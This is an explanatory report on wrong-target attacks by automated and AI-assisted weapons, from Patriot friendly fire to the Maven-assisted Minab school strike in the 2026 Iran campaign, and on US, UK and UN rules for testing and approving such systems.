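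Other weapons continue to hit friendly aircraft. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three US F-15Es in March. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to a combination of problems, some of them systemic. The Pentagon now calls such events "Incorrect Targeting", but its definition covers only attacks on US or allied forces, not attacks on civilians.

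### The cost of not firing

Patriot batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the batteries did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were going to land.

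*Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports the analyst Victoria Samson's view that the missiles Patriot intercepted in 2003 were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War, and that Patriot failed to stop Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly agrees about the speed but says that other conditions made the interceptions fairly demanding. The Board's verdict is more credible than the Army's early claims about 1991, because other sensors observed eight of the nine interceptions in 2003. In 1991, officials first reported hitting 41 of 42 Scuds, but government auditors later put the rate nearer 9 per cent.

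Missed interceptions can also kill. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, compared with three people killed in the two shootdowns of 2003. The Patriot battery there had lost accuracy after running continuously for too long. The Register (2004) reports that the Army had already modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

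After White's death the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain permission, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. No one died as a result only because Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting. Despite his criticism, Hawley still considers a high level of automation necessary against a large salvo, because people approving one shot at a time could not keep up.

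This defence applies much better to White's case than to the Tornado's. The Army could have narrowed the rules for anti-radiation missiles, or switched off attacks on that category, and still made all nine interceptions, so missile defence did not require the risk that killed the Tornado's crew. In White's case, the automatic mode that fired at a false track was also meant to fire at a real one in time. Hawley complains that the mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points where a crew could intervene without losing the speed they needed.

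## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

Staff who choose buildings to bomb usually have more time to decide than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had to act quickly because a missile might be heading for them. On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day air and missile campaign against Iran. US targeting staff used machine learning models, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike is the campaign's best-documented case of a wrong target, although the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

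### What Maven did

According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Maven Smart System that Palantir builds for the Pentagon contains at least two kinds of machine learning model. Computer vision models search satellite and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Large language models answer questions in plain English and help staff develop possible courses of action. The language model in the system was Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was already in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could carry out a strike, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

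Officials have said little about how they used Maven in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM) and ran the campaign, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop points out that he did not name the tools. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, telling a conference in May that the operation had used Maven for strike missions against 13,000 targets in 38 days. Vision of Humanity attributes both that total and the first-day figure to CENTCOM.

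Press reports make stronger claims, especially about Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first 1,000 targets. CSIS says only that Maven helped strike those targets. Senior officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) make a claim between these two, that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

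These accounts differ in how much authority they attribute to the model. If it proposed targets, any proposal could have identified the wrong building. If it only sorted a list people had drawn up, it could still have caused harm by moving a bad entry to the top or failing to flag it. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets a model first proposed.

It has published figures on how much its staff used the software. Classified use rose 89 per cent from one month to the next, and on one day the language models processed about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Neither number measures how often Maven was right. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to discuss with Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven performed in the war.

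Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30 per cent. These figures can't serve as an error rate for the campaign, because the models may have improved since and misidentifying an object in an image does not necessarily lead to a wrong attack.

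### The school in Minab

At least 157 people, the vast majority of them children, died at the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school and at least 95 others were wounded, according to Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties. Some reports put the death toll as high as 175.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut it off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. Bloomberg also reported that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. A Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, likewise blames an analyst's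 missed note and unconnected systems.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's data therefore still listed the school as part of the military site in February 2026. According to Just Security, CENTCOM officers reportedly took the coordinates from that data without checking them against current images.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. It has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, and Cooper said in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026)). That would explain why the site was on a target list, but it doesn't make the school a military target. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the investigation report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, and CENTCOM has held it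 since. The Associated Press reported in July that the Pentagon had released no findings after more than 120 days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and the report was still unpublished in late September. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

### Did AI have a part in it?

In the first weeks those officials mostly blamed people and old data. In March, The Washington Post described a probable intelligence error on the target list (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) that humans, not AI, were to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Minab. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the strike (The New Arab, 2026).

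In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review also blamed overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Staff had used Maven to cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent records, but it did not flag Minab. Erfan's openly partisan newsletter covered this under a headline saying that the Pentagon blames AI, although its text lists AI as one of several causes.

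The March and September accounts are compatible. Long before the war, the wrong entry was already in a database that people maintained. The software reportedly failed to detect an error that people trusted it to catch. None of these accounts includes evidence that a vision model examined the school and labelled it a barracks, or that Claude proposed attacking it. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, even the limited account of AI's role relies on anonymous officials as relayed by journalists.

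Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may be right if failure is defined narrowly, since software that was never supposed to check the age of a record has not malfunctioned by not checking it. But the staff seem to have believed that the software would check. If Maven and its users are assessed together, the attack counts against both.

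CENTCOM, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the official databases. The changes suggest that an automatic check of this kind was feasible, but they don't prove that Maven was to blame for Minab, because companies often improve a product after an accident it did not cause.

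### Approval as a safeguard

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets and that commanders decide on every strike. Even if that is true of all 13,000 strikes, whether the commanders' approvals are a second safeguard depends on whether they judge targets independently of Maven.

If the Just Security account is right, everyone who handled the Minab target started from the same Defense Intelligence Agency record, so their approvals were not independent checks on it. An officer who compared Maven's display with that record would have found that they agreed, and so would a third or fourth approver.

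Even reviewers who pay perfect attention to the screen will miss an error in a record that both they and the software rely on. If one target in 10,000 has a wrong record of this kind, a campaign of 13,000 targets will include 1.3 such errors on average.

A bill that three members of the House introduced in July 2026 has the same problem. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. This is a sensible guard against a model's mistakes, but the database that listed the school as a military site was presumably a non-AI source too. Checking the target against a recent photograph would have helped at Minab, and it wouldn't have mattered much whether a person or a program did it.

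People may also fail to use the information they have. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without enough checking, takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it fired on the Tornado, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as reportedly happened with the CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to catch stale records. The second form is harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

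Kane and Chaudhry write that automation bias is well documented in research on people working with machines, and that language models may make it worse because a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates looks like the product of careful work. This seems plausible, but it doesn't establish how often targeting staff would accept a wrong target, which an assurance case would have to include. That rate probably varies with training, workload and how often the software has been right before, so a figure from another job would be a weak substitute.

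Testers could measure the reviewers' miss rate directly by planting wrong targets in an exercise run at wartime pace, without telling the reviewers which ones they were, and counting how many got through. By the 3/n rule, catching all of 300 planted errors would support a miss rate below one in 100, and catching all of 3,000 would support a rate below one in 1,000. An army that holds regular exercises could feasibly plant either number, though the test would cover only mistakes that somebody foresaw.

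The table shows how many wrong attacks would remain among 13,000 proposed targets at different error rates. The catch rates apply only to the wrong targets.

| Share of proposed targets that are wrong | Reviewers catch 90% of them | Reviewers catch 99% | Reviewers catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 130 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.013 |

Only the bottom right-hand cell reaches one in a million. The top row is not absurdly pessimistic. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes a claim that Lavender, a system Israel used to pick targets in Gaza, was wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Maven is a different system with a different task, so this figure can't be used as an estimate of its error rate.

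### Time for each target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Over the whole campaign, the average was about one every four minutes. These intervals don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and staff can prepare a list long before a war.

In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people were on duty around the clock and handled 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get 29 minutes of one person's time for everything from identification to choosing a weapon. With 2,000 people, each would get 48 hours. CENTCOM's actual staffing was probably somewhere in between, and some of the 2003 work was drudgery that software does better. The comparison still shows how much less human attention each target can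 get while output stays the same.

To check a building like the school, someone has to find a recent image, compare it with the record, and look for signs of civilians. The school had also had an online presence for years. If the images are available, the check might take half an hour. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for reducing civilian harm asked for much more, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025.

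Bloomberg reported that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. At half an hour per target, one person working a 12-hour shift could check 24 targets. A team of ten could check 240, and would finish a list of 1,000 in a little over four days. That is slightly longer than the 72 hours staff traditionally take to plan a day's air sorties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Careful checking at this scale was therefore feasible with perhaps a dozen more people, or a few days' delay before attacking fixed targets.

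Verification elsewhere has reportedly been much faster. According to The National, Israeli intelligence staff sometimes spent just 20 seconds verifying one of Lavender's targets, which is hardly enough time to open a second source.

### The case for faster analysis

Stanley argues that people and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that a team in which each checks the other should make fewer. He says that reducing mistakes is his main worry as the pace increases, and that his office tests its algorithms diligently. Retired generals make a similar case. Joseph Votel, a former head of CENTCOM, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can get through much more data. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the chain of attack from AI that controls it.

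People made such mistakes before Maven reached its present role. Besides the Kunduz hospital strike, Lawfare describes an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. A program that compared every target with satellite images from the previous month might have saved the children in Minab.

The best evidence for the Pentagon's side may be a remark by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven. He said that before this software, staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If collection fell to half of their time, they could spend more than 16 times as long on analysis without slowing any attack.

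But commanders can use the time they save either to have each target checked more thoroughly or to attack more targets. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, so at least some of the gain went into attacking more targets. If the same staff work the same hours on ten times as many targets, they have a tenth of the time for each. Faster data collection has to make up for all of that lost time before the checks can be more thorough than they were before Maven.

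Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 challenged the other half of the Pentagon's case, that people make the decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Minab supports the warning about authentication. Nobody has suggested that a machine launched those missiles by itself, but the strike lacked a check on whether the target still matched its record, and the rule that a human must decide doesn't require one.

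### Thirteen wrong attacks, or almost none

If one attack in a thousand hits a wrong target, a campaign of 13,000 attacks includes about 13 wrong ones. If the rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one wrong attack in the whole campaign is about 1.3 per cent.

No official figure shows whether the true error rate is nearer one in a thousand or one in a million, but Minab is strong evidence against one in a million. If the preliminary findings are right and this was the only wrong target, the rate was one in 13,000, which is 13 times lower than one in a thousand and 77 times higher than one in a million. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about one in 510,000 to one in 2,300.

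One mistaken attack is also the lowest count consistent with those findings. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran. According to a separate report by Airwars (2026), Cooper said that Minab was the only one of these cases involving a US weapon. If he is wrong about all 38 others, and each was a separate mistaken US attack, the rate rises to one in 333. The true rate is very unlikely to be that figure, because Israel was also bombing Iran and a damaged school may have stood next to a legitimate target. But the Times count leaves out homes, shops and vehicles, where mistaken attacks are harder for outsiders to recognise. The public evidence therefore suggests a rate closer to one in a thousand than to one in a million, though it could be worse than one in a thousand.

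This rate applies to the whole process, including its databases, staff, software and weapons, and can't be divided among them. The process has also changed since then. Besides the dozens of changes to Maven, Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Even if the new version were used in another campaign of the same size and no wrong target were hit, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit of only about one in 4,300 on the rate of wrong targets.

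## Government rules for approving autonomous weapons

No published US rule sets a numerical limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, senior officials judge whether the risk is acceptable. Under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, engineers don't estimate how often software will fail when they work out how thoroughly to check it.

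### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, describes the replacement as the first major update. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart of the approval process and a working group to help weapon programmes through that process. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) saw no major new limits in it. Both versions (Department of Defense, 2012; 2023) are meant to minimise the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements.

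The directive requires realistic testing of all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers, to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected. A missile that searches for launchers, for example, must stay within the area and hours its commander chose. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. The tests must also include an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures, such as the decoys and paint patterns that ordinary test images leave out.

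Autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, generally need approval from three senior officials at two separate points.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
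| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Developers have demonstrated this, including the training and the controls |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and someone will monitor changes in the surroundings, the data and the use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
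| Correction | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Development can begin with a test plan, but fielding requires test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing.

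A new version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures put it outside the earlier approval. Someone has to decide whether the changes are that large, and nobody can judge this for a retrained model without new tests. The rule for fuzes is stricter and requires a review of any altered design.

The directive also requires developers to show that they can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This is sensible too, since in 1991 corrected software reached the Patriot battery at Dhahran a day after the battery failed to intercept a Scud missile. But a team that updates its model every week has a strong incentive to treat each update as minor.

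### Weapons that skip the senior review

Many weapons with autonomous functions do not need approval from the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator selects their targets. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are also exempt, if they fire only at objects. Two smaller exemptions cover similar systems that defend drones, and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against objects. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons.

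If the current directive had applied in 2003, Patriot's automatic mode would probably have been exempt from senior review as a supervised defence system. Commanders chose the targets in the 2026 Iran campaign, so those strikes didn't require senior review either. The Maven software may not count as a weapon system, since staff use it at a desk to find and rank targets. If it doesn't, the directive's testing requirements don't cover it, although other Pentagon policies on software and AI still do.

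A defensive weapon has to fire without waiting for permission because an incoming missile moves so fast. A review of the weapon would take place years before the attack, so the missile's speed is no reason for officials to skip it. A better reason is that armed forces have used such systems since the 1980s and know them well, but that reason becomes weaker if developers replace the systems' written rules with a learned model.

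### "Acceptable" without a number

The directive sets no maximum failure probability. It requires tests to meet a "sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so officials should demand more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. Two groups of officials could both truthfully report that they had followed the directive while requiring very different amounts of evidence. By the 3/n rule, a group that accepts a model that mislabels one civilian vehicle in 100 needs a test of about 300 vehicles without an error, while a group that insists on one in 100,000 needs about 300,000.

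Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the directive gives no values. The same official oversees the writing of concrete, testable requirements for the weapons' "non-AI elements". For the AI elements, the corresponding task is to write testable requirements for carrying out the Pentagon's ethical principles. One of those principles is reliability, but it also has no figure attached.

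Outsiders cannot learn from past decisions what error rate officials consider acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review in the review's first seven years. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had, so there may have been no reviews or several secret ones.

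The 2023 text still appears to be in force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated the text's review process as current in summer 2026. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) called for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon does not seem to have issued a new version by early December.

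### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

Weapons developers also work under MIL-STD-882E, a Department of Defense (2012) standard for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk from those that remain. For many mechanical parts, engineers can estimate failure rates from the record of similar parts. Most software is written for one application and has no such record, so the standard uses a different method for it.

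Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), who work on weapon technology for the US Navy, explain the method in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. Engineers first assess how bad the result could be if a software function fails. They then place the function in a control category, from 1 for the most autonomous to 5 for software with no effect on safety. The severity and the control category together give a criticality index, which determines the "level of rigour", a list of analyses and tests that the developers must complete.

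If a learned model decides whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, mislabeling a bus could kill the people inside, so the severity is catastrophic, the worst grade. The rest of the assessment depends on what surrounds the model.

| How the weapon uses the model | Control category | Criticality index | Analysis of the code itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires at whatever the model labels a launcher, and nobody can step in | 1, autonomous | 1 | Required |
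| The weapon fires in the same way, but a separate safeguard has time to stop it | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | Required |
| The model supplies a label, and independent checks stand between the label and the attack | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Not required |

"Semi-autonomous" means something different in the standard than in Directive 3000.09. A weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches, ready to stop it, is autonomous under the directive, but its software could fall in the standard's semi-autonomous category.

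No row includes an error rate, so two models in the same row need the same level of rigour even if one makes a hundred times as many mistakes. The listed tests may well expose the worse one, though.

### Why a neural network cannot earn the top grade

For the most critical functions, developers have to examine the code in detail. One common technique tests whether every condition in a decision affects the result. Suppose a conventional program calls a vehicle a launcher if it is long, has a hot engine and carries a raised tube. A tester can cover the whole rule with four tests, one using a vehicle that meets all three conditions and three using vehicles that each fail a different condition, to check that the answer changes.

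The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and contains few decisions of this kind, so a tester could probably exercise nearly all of it with a handful of images. The network distinguishes a bus from a launcher using numbers it learned in training, often millions of them, which this kind of analysis does not examine.

Testing every possible input is not feasible either, since even a small image has far too many possible versions.

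Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that developers would probably find it impossible to complete the full level of rigour for a learned function whose failure could be catastrophic. They wrote in 2021 that no guidance existed for analysing the safety of such functions, and that this would prevent the Navy from certifying systems that contain them.

In practice, a gap in the analysis may not stop a weapon from being approved, because a separate Pentagon instruction names officials who can accept the remaining risk. Nagy and Sivapragasam list the people with an interest in the outcome. They include the programme manager, who accepts the safety risk while "pressured to meet military requirement", and the service member who will use the weapon, who assumes that it is safe and does not know how little analysis it has had.

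The standard is overdue for revision. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, without saying how many concern machine learning. The group had not yet decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian ones. The standard's one recent change, in September 2023, came from a plan to reduce civilian harm that the Pentagon has since abandoned.

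### Lowering the grade by adding a person

If developers can't complete the analysis for the top grade, they can try to move the model into a lower one, as Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend. Before using a learned function in a critical role, developers should explain why ordinary code would not be enough and why a person or a conventional device cannot check the result. If no such check is possible, they should document the function's weaknesses, the source of its training data, and whether anyone independent will review that data.

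The Navy engineers developed these recommendations on a hypothetical system that clearly resembles a guided weapon. Two robots walk through a town to deliver hazardous packages to one person. A neural network, trained partly on artificial pictures of that person's profile, guides the robots over the last stretch. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, use the same robots to show how a person can reduce the software's autonomy. On-screen controls let the operator check the recipient by eye, cancel the delivery, take over the steering or switch from the learned function to a conventional one. They write that with a person involved in this way, the function is less critical and "no code check is required".

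This is good engineering if the person catches the model's mistakes, but the grade depends on the person's role in the design, not on a measured catch rate. Nagy and Miller give the example of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and must distinguish a missile launcher from a hospital tower or church steeple. That model could receive the same grade whether the operator catches nine in ten of its wrong labels or half.

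A strict reading of the third category would avoid much of this problem, because it requires the checks to be independent. The crew that shot down the Tornado would not have qualified, since the missing identification reply misled both the crew and the computer. Officers who approved the school in Minab as a target from the same outdated record as everyone else would not have qualified either. An evaluator could insist on results from tests with planted errors before counting the operator as a check. Nagy and Miller's method is less demanding. Analysts use colours to mark how well the person and the machine can each do a task, and Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the marks are subjective.

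Their list of possible failures is more useful. They count 31 root causes and at least 15 functions in a weapon's life, which gives at least 465 combinations to examine. In one example, a ship at sea downloads new data for a weapon over a poor connection that drops several times. The crew no longer has the checksums that would reveal a damaged file, and everyone believes the copy is good. The directive's emphasis on rapid reprogramming encourages programmes to update their models more often, and each update is another chance for such a failure.

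### The push for speed in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry report that the board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, including the testing requirements that the directive's own waiver leaves in place. Kane and Chaudhry do not report that it has done so, and they consider much of the board's work long overdue.

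The strategy also requires the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. In that time, testers could run a model on a large set of labelled images they already have. At 1,000 images an hour, it could process 720,000, and a perfect score would support an error rate below one in 240,000 for similar images. But 30 days is far too short to collect images from a new region, or to find out in exercises whether operators catch the new model's mistakes. In May the department increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that its capacity to evaluate them did not grow to match.

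On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The journalist Stephanie Weaver described it in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) as an order to the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it, while setting the same one-month deadline for new models.

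Advocates of speed argue that an enemy who adopts AI sooner may win. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He may well be right about software that drafts letters or schedules repairs. But nobody can weigh those risks for a model that picks targets without knowing roughly how often it is wrong, and the board can now waive the kind of testing needed to find out.

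Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September. Two months later, an internal memo set the first deadlines for creating it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Some senators want to make the existing rules harder to waive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, which should put it beyond the board's authority. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. These reports could be the most useful part of the bill, because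 near misses are far more common than wrongful attacks and would provide evidence sooner.

The committee endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill on 3 December.

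### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool, and NPR reported their answers:

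- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment.

The first answer could be a good sign, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked. The other two are more worrying. But the survey doesn't show how often weapon programmes break the rules, because it covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage, and included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons.

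Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the guidelines are only a memo, not a formal instruction. Weapons are subject to a stricter rule, Directive 3000.09, which requires their AI to be consistent with the ethical principles on which the guidelines are based and requires monitoring after fielding. If any of the three officials who didn't know about monitoring was building a weapon, that programme still has to arrange the monitoring the directive requires.

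The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026, or one for every 126 reported uses of AI. The GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. It recommended fixing the staff shortage and setting clear responsibilities for the forum that discusses these problems. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

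### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's closest equivalent to the US directive is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to all defence AI, not just weapons. Project teams must assess a system's risks, including ethical ones, throughout its life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Designated senior officers are responsible for the policy and report on its implementation in *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025).

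British policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase leaves about as much to official judgement as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither the ministry nor the Pentagon has a general numerical limit on attacks against the wrong target. But a British project team has to justify more kinds of software than an American one, so JSP 936 would cover a desk-based targeting program like Maven even if nobody considered it a weapon.

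International rules are at a much earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

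The experts would find it hard to include a failure probability in that text. A government cannot test another country's secret targeting model, and publishing the test images would help an enemy learn to fool it. Rules about permitted targets, areas and human supervision are easier to write, though outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance with them.

### Human control of nuclear launch

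Governments have mostly said that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which avoids the question of how reliable an AI system would have to be. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence act passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

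President Trump has taken a similar position. Good Morning America reports that he told Time magazine in April 2026 that humans would always make lethal decisions, adding "I wouldn't allow AI to do it." The 2024 act states a policy, whereas the Senate committee's 2027 draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

A ban is easier to follow than a failure limit because a designer can leave the launch decision out of the software. But the ban doesn't cover software used to inform the President. A model that examines 100,000 satellite readings a year and wrongly reports an attack once per million readings would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. A human would still decide whether to respond, but perhaps within minutes and based mainly on that alarm. The 2022 review did mention actions that inform the President. The Senate committee left out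 a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to also ban AI from nuclear targeting.

### Official judgement or fixed numbers?

There is good reason to leave the decision on conventional weapons to officials, because the acceptable error rate depends on the situation. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away may reasonably accept a higher risk of hitting the wrong object than anyone should accept in a planned attack on a building. A single limit for both would either leave the ship undefended or permit careless bombing.

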